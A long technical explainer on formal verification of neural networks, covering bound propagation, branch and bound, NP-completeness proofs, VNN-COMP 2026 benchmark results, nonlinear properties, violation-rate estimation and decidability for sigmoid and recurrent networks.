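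With both constants at 100, the encoding would still be correct, but the first attempt would give h ≤ (z + 100)/2 and allow y to reach 51. In a network with many undecided units, constants this loose give the solver little useful information until it has split almost all of them. This is one reason tools compute tight bounds on every unit before they call a mixed-integer solver. Sälzer and Lange point out that suitable constants are in general guaranteed to exist only if the query bounds every input.

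Like Reluplex, the method is complete because the switches have finitely many settings and each setting leaves a linear program. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses the method for smaller networks.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

For larger networks, solving a linear program for every case takes too long. Today's leading tools avoid the linear program by using bound propagation, which bounds each undecided ReLU above and below with straight lines. It then works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each unit with the appropriate line until a weighted sum of the inputs bounds the output. The maximum of this sum over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger.

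In the example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so bound propagation gives the bound (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which again comes to 1.5. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly and for many cases at once.

The line below the ReLU involves a choice. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the property. Suppose we want to prove that the output never falls below x₁. The lower line gives

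y − x₁ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁).

With α = 0 this can be as low as −1, which proves nothing. With α = 1 it is always 0, which completes the proof. To prove instead that the output never falls below x₂, the right choice is α = 0. α,β-CROWN starts with some slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used in training. The α in its name refers to these slopes.

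If the bound is still too weak, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the query into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each again. It repeats this procedure, called branch and bound, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

Within a case, the verifier also has to use the assumption that defines it. Take the property y ≥ x₁ again, in the case where the ReLU is off. There y = x₂, and x₂ − x₁ can be as low as −1 somewhere in the square. But this case covers only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂. Adding β(x₁ − x₂), for any β ≥ 0, can only lower the expression there, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

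y − x₁ ≥ x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₂ − x₁).

With β = 1 the bound is 0, which proves the case. α,β-CROWN uses such multipliers, also found by gradient ascent, to account for its splits without solving a linear program.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can split on every undecided ReLU and solves the linear problem that remains exactly. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim that it is complete for ReLU networks and will return true or false given enough time (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

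Other tools take the same approach but describe a layer's possible outputs differently. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, shapes that record how several quantities vary together, whereas interval bounds treat them as independent. NNV and nnenum use star sets, regions described by linear constraints, and can compute the exact outputs of a ReLU network given enough time. NeuralSAT combines bounding with the conflict learning of modern Boolean solvers, so that a contradiction in one branch rules out similar branches.

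### What interval bounds cannot prove

Interval bounds are still attractive because they need only one pass through the network. They are also easy to use during training to make networks easier to verify. Better training might make these bounds sufficient.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval bounds cannot prove. They also proved a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. Given any radius below 1, they construct a finite set of points, 2 apart from one another, for which interval bounds cannot prove robust classification at that radius.

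The general theorem shows that, for a given network, there is a specification that defeats it, not that a single specification defeats every network. In fact, the same three researchers had proved earlier that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are also arbitrarily close to the true range. That result does not show that training will find such networks or that they will be of a practical size.

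A verifier that splits only the input region can be incomplete, even for a network with one undecided ReLU. In the max example, cutting the square into 10,000 small squares with sides of 0.01 and applying interval bounds to each proves y ≤ 1.01. No finer grid proves y ≤ 1, because the small square of side s in the corner at (1, 1) always gives the bound 1 + s. The triangle relaxation halves the excess to s/2 but does not remove it. A single split on the ReLU is enough to prove y ≤ 1.

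Splitting the input region is still often better in practice than splitting on ReLUs. When a network has few inputs and the property holds with some margin, the boxes soon become small enough that most ReLUs are always active or always inactive within each box. PyRAT splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLUs for large ones.

### The worst case

All these methods may have to consider a number of cases that doubles with each undecided ReLU. Twenty undecided ReLUs allow about a million combinations, and fifty allow about 10¹⁵. A cleverer method probably could not avoid this growth for all queries, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, and that an efficient method for deciding all such queries would also give an efficient method for every other problem whose solutions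 are quick to check. Researchers have looked for efficient methods for many of those problems for decades without finding any.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the first proof that deciding these queries is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of it. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not rule out that every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which takes one bit per unit, and then solve the remaining linear program in polynomial time. Their method shows that if a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. It also shows that queries can be decided in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

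The other half of the proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a verification query. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of such queries. Ladner and colleagues describe how its proposer, Edoardo Manino, turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs.

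Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause such as "A or B or not C", the values of the parts sum to t = a + b + (1 − c). The unit ReLU(1 − t) outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The first output can be 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

So far this works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a linear condition on the inputs that allows both values also allows everything in between. Intermediate values can cheat. Take the contradictory formula "A and not A", with each part repeated three times to make a clause. The first output is

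y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3a) − ReLU(3a − 2).

It is 0 at a = 0 and at a = 1, as it should be, but at a = ½ it is 1, as if "half true" satisfied both clauses. The remaining 2v units exclude such inputs. For one variable, the second output can be

y₂ = ½ − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(a − ½),

which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive everywhere between. The query then asks for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

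Katz and colleagues got this check on the inputs wrong. Their version was meant to accept only values very close to 0 or 1, but it accepts every value between them, including ½. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, and Sälzer and Lange then strengthened it. The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Restricting a network to a simple design will therefore not usually make verification easy in the worst case.

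NP-completeness describes only the hardest queries, and even queries built from 3-SAT can be manageable. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 100 formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools settled all 100 in 2026. NNV and n2v found an input for every satisfiable formula but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. A satisfying input is short evidence that a tool may find by luck, but nobody knows of evidence for unsatisfiability that is always short. Proving that a property holds is the harder case because it means proving that a query is unsatisfiable.

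### What the tools settled in 2026

The yearly competition tests the methods on networks that researchers and companies propose. They submit benchmarks, which are sets of related queries with a time limit for each query. The limits in one benchmark should total at most six hours, though two benchmarks ran over. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks, with an average limit of about 140 seconds per query.

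On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received scores proportional to their points, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Queries settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
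| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 |

The tools' order differs in places between the two columns because every benchmark counts equally, even though one has 1,080 queries and another has 12. For example, Bright settled more queries than NNV but entered only 11 benchmarks. Penalties for wrong verdicts also reduced NeuralSAT's score on the largest benchmark to zero. The scores also reflect tuning, since developers choose their tool's settings for each benchmark.

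Results on a few individual benchmarks are a better guide than the totals to whether tools can verify a particular network. The last column shows the results of a good tool other than the two leaders.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Best tool | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
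| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

On the CIFAR-100 networks, which sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and found 33 counterexamples within 100 seconds each. It left the other 40 queries undecided. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images that simple bound propagation could verify. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of the 200 remaining properties, so the 127 proofs show how much branch and bound adds.

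VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, though not necessarily the hardest to verify, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Its images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 150,528 inputs, but a given query may fix many of them. Ladner and colleagues describe queries that range from changing a single pixel to changing all the inputs. They do not state how many inputs vary in each of the 18 queries, or by how much. When only one pixel changes, most units in the early layers keep their values, so few ReLUs there are undecided. The 18 proofs show that tools can process a network of this size, but not that they can prove robustness to substantial changes across a whole image.

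By contrast, the drone benchmark uses a network with just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled more than nine of its 80 queries. The ReluSplitter benchmark shows the effect of undecided ReLUs more directly. Each of its networks is an existing network rewritten to have more undecided ReLUs while computing exactly the same function, and the rewritten version is harder to verify.

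Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers gives a better idea of how much computation routine use takes. Measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, requires thousands of verdicts per network. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%, with the share ranging from 1.3% to 14% across the networks. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 queries, deliberately including many of the slow or unsettled ones, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

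Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the methods described above, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. It settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several groups, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track. This suggests that a small team can now build a competitive verifier in months, perhaps one tailored to its own networks. It doesn't show that an AI agent could have invented the field's methods, because most of Vibecheck's ingredients came from the published literature.

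## Properties that are not linear

A car with adaptive cruise control follows another car at a distance p and gains on it at a speed c. If braking can reduce c at a rate B, the car needs a distance of c²/(2B) to stop gaining, so it can avoid a collision only if 2Bp ≥ c². This condition is not linear because c is squared. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the condition, with B = 100, to define what a neural network controller may do.

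The controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 units of time. It may leave the closing speed c unchanged only if the car could still brake in time at the next decision, which means 200(p − 0.1c) > c², where p is the distance. Suppose p is 10 and c is 40. The car needs a distance of 8 to brake, so it is still safe, but if it waits, the distance shrinks to 6. The controller must therefore start braking now. The rule for choosing an acceleration a freely also contains the term 2ap, a product of the network's output and one of its inputs. A controller that always follows the rules never causes a collision, however long the drive lasts, so it remains to prove that the network follows them.

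Squares also appear in Euclidean distance, and sines and cosines in many physical laws. Probabilities and averages over a region are a different matter, because they depend on how many inputs behave in a certain way. Linear arithmetic can express only whether some input does or whether all of them do. (An average over ten inputs is no problem, since a formula can contain ten copies of the network and add up their outputs. An average over every input in a region would need infinitely many copies.)

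### Enclosing a curve in straight lines

A tool that accepts only linear constraints can prove a nonlinear property if the user replaces the nonlinear constraint with linear ones that allow everything it allows. This relaxes the property, just as the triangle relaxes a ReLU.

A verifier can prove robustness within a Euclidean distance r of a chosen image by checking a box that lets each input change by up to r, because the box contains the ball of radius r. With two inputs, the box's corners lie about 1.4r from the centre, so the box approximates the ball fairly closely. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which puts the corners √3072·r, or about 55r, from the centre. The ball then fills less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the box, and a network may well be robust throughout the ball but fail elsewhere in the box. If the verifier returns a counterexample more than r from the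 image, it has not established whether the network is robust within the ball.

A box of half-width r/55 lies inside the ball, so any counterexample in the box is also a counterexample for the ball. But a proof for the box does not cover the rest of the ball, so treating it as a proof for the whole ball can certify a false property.

Adding more linear constraints to the box can approximate the ball much more closely. For any point in the ball, the sizes of the changes to the inputs add up to at most 55r, and linear arithmetic can express this limit. With it, at most about 55 inputs can change by the full r, and the farthest allowed point is 7.4r from the centre instead of 55r.

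Extra variables help further, because a Euclidean distance can be calculated two numbers at a time. For example, if x = √(a² + b²) and y = √(c² + d²), then √(a² + b² + c² + d²) = √(x² + y²). Each step describes a circle, which a 32-sided polygon encloses closely. For 3,072 inputs, this takes 3,071 polygons and about 98,000 inequalities, and every allowed point is within 1.06r of the centre. The main difficulty in approximating a ball is therefore the number of constraints, provided that the solver accepts extra variables.

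Bound propagation can work with the ball directly instead of enclosing it in a box. It ends with a weighted sum of the inputs, whose maximum over a ball of radius r is its value at the centre plus r·√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), where the w's are the weights. Over the box, the second term becomes r·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is 55 times larger if all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude.

Products need an envelope. Let q stand for xy, with x and y both between 0 and 1. The standard linear envelope is

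q ≥ 0, q ≥ x + y − 1, q ≤ x, q ≤ y.

Each inequality comes from multiplying two non-negative numbers. For example, (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0 rearranges to xy ≥ x + y − 1. At the centre of the square, where both inputs are 0.5, the envelope allows any value of q from 0 to 0.5, although the true product xy is 0.25.

For example, the property that xy ≤ 0.3 whenever x + y ≤ 1 is true, since the product never exceeds 0.25, but the envelope allows values up to 0.5 and so cannot prove it. Splitting both ranges at 0.5 divides the square into quarters, each with its own envelope. In the quarter with x ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ 0.5, one of the upper bounds becomes q ≤ (x + y)/2 − 0.25, which is at most 0.25 when x + y ≤ 1. The other three quarters give the same limit, so one round of splitting proves the property.

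The envelope is wrong by at most s²/4 in a square with side s, and a grid of 256 small squares brings the error below 0.001. This is practical for two variables, but if the property multiplies many different variables, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number that need splitting.

Splitting also never finishes for some true properties. For example, (x − y)² is never negative, but suppose a verifier receives it as x² − 2xy + y² and encloses each term separately. At the center of a small square of side s on the diagonal, the envelope's upper bound on xy is s²/4 too large, so the lower bound on the whole expression is no better than −s²/2. Smaller squares bring this bound closer to zero, but it never reaches zero. A fine enough grid would prove the weaker property (x − y)² ≥ −0.001. The method therefore works for properties that hold with some margin, and the amount of work depends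 on the size of that margin.

### Computing the property inside the network

One can append the calculation of a curved property to the network, leaving only a simple comparison for the query, instead of approximating the property by hand. The competition's power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, does this. Its networks take the loads on the grid as input, between 22 and 402 numbers, and predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, a planning problem that includes deciding how much each generator should produce.

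Ladner and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that a prediction should at least approximately satisfy. The power entering and leaving each node must balance, power lines must stay within their thermal limits, and generator output and voltages must stay within their ranges. The flow along a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. The second part of each network calculates how much the prediction violates each constraint, so the query only has to compare that amount with a threshold.

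α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. These were not all easy. The proposers had chosen the size of the changes in load and the thresholds so that a simple gradient search would not find a counterexample, and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 17 properties.

The approach moves the nonlinearity from the property into the network. The part that predicts the solution contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, but the combined network is no longer piecewise linear, so the verifier has to bound the sines and products itself and may have to return "unknown". The added part also has to be checked, because if it contains a wrong formula, the verifier's answer will be correct for that formula but not necessarily for the intended property.

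LinearizeNN, the benchmark about a taxiing aircraft, shows that the same trick can be free of that cost. Another research project had approximated the aircraft's neural controller with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region, and the proposers wanted to know whether the network stays within a margin of them. The network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the simulated camera image. For each region the property has the form

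A·x + b + L ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + U,

where x is the input, y is the output, A and b define the linear formula, and L and U set the margin. This is already linear. The skip connection that carries the inputs to the output side, and the layer that evaluates the formula there, compute only weighted sums, so they add no curve. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample, although one of the nine was SobolBox, whose "proofs" rest on sampling.

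The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark LSNC-ReLU to verify that a controller keeps a drone stable. The drone's equations of motion involve trigonometric functions, so the team trained a small ReLU network to approximate them and used that network in the query, which made the whole query piecewise linear. Unlike an envelope, which encloses the product it replaces, the trained network does not enclose the real motion. The 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN found therefore apply to the approximated drone. Extending them to the real equations would require a bound on the approximation error, which the benchmark's description doesn't give.

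### Nonlinear terms in the query itself

VNN-LIB 2.0 can multiply variables, so the user can write some curved properties directly. If X[0] is the distance to the car ahead and X[1] is the closing speed, the condition that the car can still brake in time is one line:

```
(assert (>= (* 200.0 X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])))
```

The 2026 competition's benchmark with nonlinear constraints is about adaptive cruise control. All 50 queries concern a single network, and the average time limit was about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they published their results, so its constraints may differ from the braking rules above. The table compares the results with those for the power-flow benchmark, where the nonlinear terms are inside the network. Each entry gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

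| Tool | Power flow (69 queries) | Cruise control (50 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 + 6 | 34 + 16 |
| Vibecheck | 60 + 6 | 32 + 17 |
| PyRAT | 34 + 6 | 32 + 17 |
| NNV | 16 + 3 | 18 + 1 |
| n2v | 13 + 3 | 23 + 16 |

α,β-CROWN settled every cruise-control query, but the numbers don't quite fit together. If it proved 34 properties, only 16 are left to be false, yet Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one query therefore has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample.

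A rule about rounding probably explains this. The organisers run the network on each submitted counterexample. If the input meets its conditions exactly but the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, and tools that reported a proof get no penalty. α,β-CROWN received no penalty on this benchmark, so the disputed counterexample was presumably such a near miss. Near misses can also occur with linear properties, but they matter here because a full score does not mean that the tools agreed on every query.

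A solver may treat a nonlinear function in much the same way whether it is written in the query or computed inside the network. Agate, one of the competition's newer tools, merges every network and property into a single network before it starts. Writing the function in the query still helps the user, because the software does the rewriting. The network file stays unchanged, and the user doesn't have to add layers by hand and risk encoding the wrong formula.

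### What share of the inputs fail?

A counterexample shows that a property is false but not how often it fails. If one network violates a property on a tiny part of the region and another violates it almost everywhere, a verifier returns sat for both. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the property. It treats the inputs as points on a fine grid so that they can be counted.

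They also give an algorithm that computes the violation rate exactly using an ordinary verifier. For a box of inputs, it first checks whether any input violates the property. If none does, the box's rate is 0%. Otherwise it checks whether any input satisfies the property, and if none does, the rate is 100%. If the box contains both kinds, the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the checks on each half. For a toy network with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it counts 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

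The wedge where Bollig's second network errs by more than 0.1 shows why this gets slow. One query rules out such errors in the 90% of the square where x₂ is at least 1. The rest takes far longer because the wedge has a slanted edge, and any box that the edge crosses contains inputs from both inside and outside the wedge. The algorithm has to keep splitting the boxes along the whole edge until it reaches single grid points. With more input variables, the edge becomes a higher-dimensional surface, and the number of boxes along it grows very quickly.

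Counting is also harder than searching in theory. Marzari and colleagues prove that computing the violation rate is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. An efficient counting method would also show whether any solutions exist, so it would solve the NP-complete problem of finding a counterexample. Their proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT by Katz and colleagues. With the corrected check on the inputs, the translation produces exactly one violating input for each way of satisfying the formula, which the counting argument requires.

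In their experiments, the exact algorithm took 3 to 4 hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. A faster verifier than the 2018 one they used would shorten the running time, but the number of boxes would grow at the same rate.

Their alternative, CountingProVe, estimates the rate from a small part of the region. It samples some violating inputs and cuts the region so that about half of the samples fall on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining box is small enough to count the violating inputs in it exactly. It then doubles that count once for every cut. Each violating input has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving each cut, wherever the cut falls, so the estimate is correct on average.

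A single result could still be far too high. The algorithm therefore runs t times, divides each result by 2^β for a small β, and keeps the lowest. A quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so each divided result is too high with probability at most 2^−β, and all t are too high with probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, about 0.8%. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit on the violation rate in the same way. Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the resulting interval, but either limit could be wrong, so 98.4% is the safer figure.

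They applied this to property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues had refuted for nearly every network they checked. The violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22% for one network and between 0.45% and 5.01% for another. Each interval took about four hours to compute.

Random sampling would have done better here. About 26,500 random samples are enough to estimate any violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many input dimensions the network has, and a network as small as ACAS Xu can process that many in seconds. CountingProVe could have an advantage where violations are so rare that random samples miss them, since its last step uses a verifier, but the ACAS Xu results don't test that case.

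Sampling requires many tests when the acceptable violation rate is tiny. If n random inputs produce no violation, we can be 99% confident that the rate is below about 4.6/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion random inputs without a violation.

Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer conformal prediction, a more refined way to use samples. In its simplest form, the tool runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest error. A new input drawn in the same way then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger error. NNV's developers say that this method scales better to large networks than their exact methods but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

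All these rates depend on where the inputs come from. The violation rate gives every point in the region equal weight, but real aircraft meet in some positions far more often than in others, so a rate of 3% over the region could mean a failure every day or almost never. Samples can be drawn from recorded or simulated encounters instead of uniformly, but the result then applies to future encounters only as far as they resemble the ones sampled.

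### What remains of the restriction

Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the conditions verifiers work with are "most commonly linear". Most queries are still linear in 2026, but users are no longer strictly limited to them. The leading tools accept products in the query and sines inside the network, and they settled nearly all the competition queries of both kinds.

Linear arithmetic still guarantees an answer, given enough time. An exact answer remains possible in principle when variables are multiplied together, because Alfred Tarski's method decides any formula built from sums and products of real variables. The known general methods become impractical beyond a handful of variables, but they may still be useful for a controller with two or three inputs, since the inputs are the only variables left once every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

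No algorithm can settle every query that involves sines over an unlimited range. The solutions of sin(x) = 0 are evenly spaced, so a formula can use them to represent the integers, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. A bounded input region rules out this construction, but a verifier that relies on enclosures can still run forever on a property that holds with no margin.

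An unsat verdict on a nonlinear property is as good as one on a linear property, provided the enclosures are sound, but the user can be less sure of getting a verdict. The standard format still cannot express questions about what share of inputs has a property. The grammar Roy and colleagues define for VNN-LIB 2.0 has no operator for a probability or for an average over a region, so anyone who needs such a number has to use a separate method.

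## Networks that are not piecewise linear

A linear property, such as "this output never exceeds 1", can still lead to a query beyond linear arithmetic if the network is not piecewise linear. Many networks use activation functions that curve everywhere. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also multiply together quantities that each depend on the input.

### Sigmoid, tanh, softmax and attention

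The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1).

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.88 at z = 2. The tanh function is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Neither has a straight piece, so no finite list of linear cases describes either function exactly.

Softmax turns a list of scores a₁, …, aₙ into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these powers. With two scores, the first weight is σ(a₁ − a₂), the sigmoid of their difference. A verifier can ignore a softmax at the end of a classifier, but not one inside a network, because later layers use the weights.

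Transformers use softmax in this way. A transformer processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and represents each position by a list of numbers. An attention head then replaces each position with a weighted average over the sequence. In Bollig's definition, the calculation for a position x in a sequence z₁, …, zₘ has four steps:

1. Compute a query q = Qx, and for each position i a key kᵢ = Kzᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vzᵢ. Training has fixed the matrices Q, K and V, so these are all weighted sums.
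2. Give each position the score aᵢ = q·kᵢ/√n, where n is the length of a key.
3. Turn the scores into weights pᵢ with softmax.
4. Output p₁v₁ + … + pₘvₘ.

Only the first step is linear. The second multiplies the query by the keys, which all depend on the input. The third exponentiates and divides, and the fourth multiplies again. In the smallest example, the sequence has two positions holding single numbers x₁ and x₂, and Q, K and V are all 1. The output at the first position is

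y = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, with p₂ = σ(x₁x₂ − x₁²) and p₁ = 1 − p₂.

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 1.73.

### Tarski's exponential problem

A formula can describe a sigmoid unit exactly if the logic allows products and the exponential function, since y = σ(z) is equivalent to y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. Tarski's method can decide formulas with products, and in 1951 he asked whether an algorithm could still decide every formula if the exponential function were added. Such an algorithm would settle every query about networks of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units.

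Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved a converse in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. Their networks may also use NLReLU, a less common activation function that outputs ln(ReLU(z) + 1). If an algorithm could settle every query about networks with all four kinds of unit, the answer to Tarski's question would be yes.

The proof builds the logarithm out of the four functions. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1,

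ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the value of ln 0.5. The inverse functions need no extra construction, because a query can require a unit's output to equal x and leave its input unknown. Inverting the logarithm gives the exponential, and ln(ab) = ln a + ln b gives multiplication. A verifier's query cannot express formulas containing "for all", so Isac and colleagues rely on a theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, which reduces Tarski's question to formulas that need only "there exists".

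Without NLReLU, the proof works in only one direction. Networks of sigmoid and tanh units might therefore be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues report that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are known to be decidable. Roughly, the exponentials in these networks apply only to weighted sums of the inputs, and the identity eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ·eᵇ turns them into products of new variables, which Tarski's original method can handle.

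Tarski's question appears to have still been open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described a positive answer as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if the real version of Schanuel's conjecture is true, as *Analogues of Shepherdson's Theorem for a language with exponentiation* (2023) recounts. Roughly, Schanuel's conjecture says that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from the rules for exponents. The conjecture matters because computing two expressions to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference between them, but can never confirm that they are equal. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) works towards an explicit list of axioms that would settle every statement of this kind if the conjecture holds. Even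 then, a practical verifier would be unlikely, because the methods for products alone are already too slow for most networks.

The theoretical obstacle disappears if the verifier may sometimes report a near miss as a counterexample. Isac and colleagues show that adding a few units to a network reduces checking any quantifier-free linear property to checking whether a single output can reach 0. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) reaches 0 exactly when a and b are both at least 0. With a tolerance of ε, the verifier only has to determine whether the output can reach −ε. If it can't, no counterexample exists, and the tolerance does not weaken the proof. If it can, the input found may only come close to violating the property.

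An algorithm can always solve the version of the problem that allows a tolerance, provided the input region is bounded. A sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so the weights limit how fast the network's output can change, and testing a fine enough grid of inputs gives the answer. The grid would be impractically large for most networks, but better methods exist. This version is NP-complete, like the exact problem for ReLU networks.

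### Sequences of any length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and computes the next state from the current one and the new item. If the sequence has exactly 20 items, a verifier can chain together 20 copies of this step. With ReLU units, the result is an ordinary ReLU network, which linear arithmetic can handle.

Bollig proves that when input sequences can be any length, no algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whether some sequence makes the final output at least ½. The proof constructs networks that check solutions to Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. In this problem, each letter of an alphabet adds one string of digits to a top row and another to a bottom row, and the question is whether any sequence of letters makes the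 rows equal. For example, if A adds 1 to the top and 11 to the bottom, and B adds 110 to the top and 10 to the bottom, then AB is a solution because both rows read 1110.

A single hidden number p can store a whole row. It starts at 0, and each new digit u changes it to (p + u)/2. For 1110 it takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.4375. Different rows always give different numbers if every letter's digits start with 1, which can be arranged. The two rows therefore match exactly when

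r = ½(p_top + 1 − p_bottom)

equals ½. After A alone r is 0.375, and after AB it is 0.5. To replace "equals" with "is at least", the proof uses r(1 − r), which reaches ¼ only at r = ½.

The update depends on the letter, so the network has separate hidden units for each letter. It subtracts 1 from every unit that doesn't belong to the letter just read. The stored numbers never exceed 1, so the ReLU sets those units to zero. In the full proof, Bollig treats the stored numbers as the probabilities of a randomised machine, which makes the product r(1 − r) easy to build.

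The construction needs unlimited precision because each digit it reads takes up one more binary digit of p. A real computer rounds, so the hidden state has only finitely many possible values, and an algorithm could in principle explore them all. But ten 32-bit hidden numbers allow about 2 × 10⁹⁶ states. Fixed precision doesn't make ordinary ReLU networks easy to verify either. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification of networks with rounded arithmetic is PSPACE-hard for properties written in terms of bits, so it is probably harder than verification with ideal real numbers, which is NP-complete.

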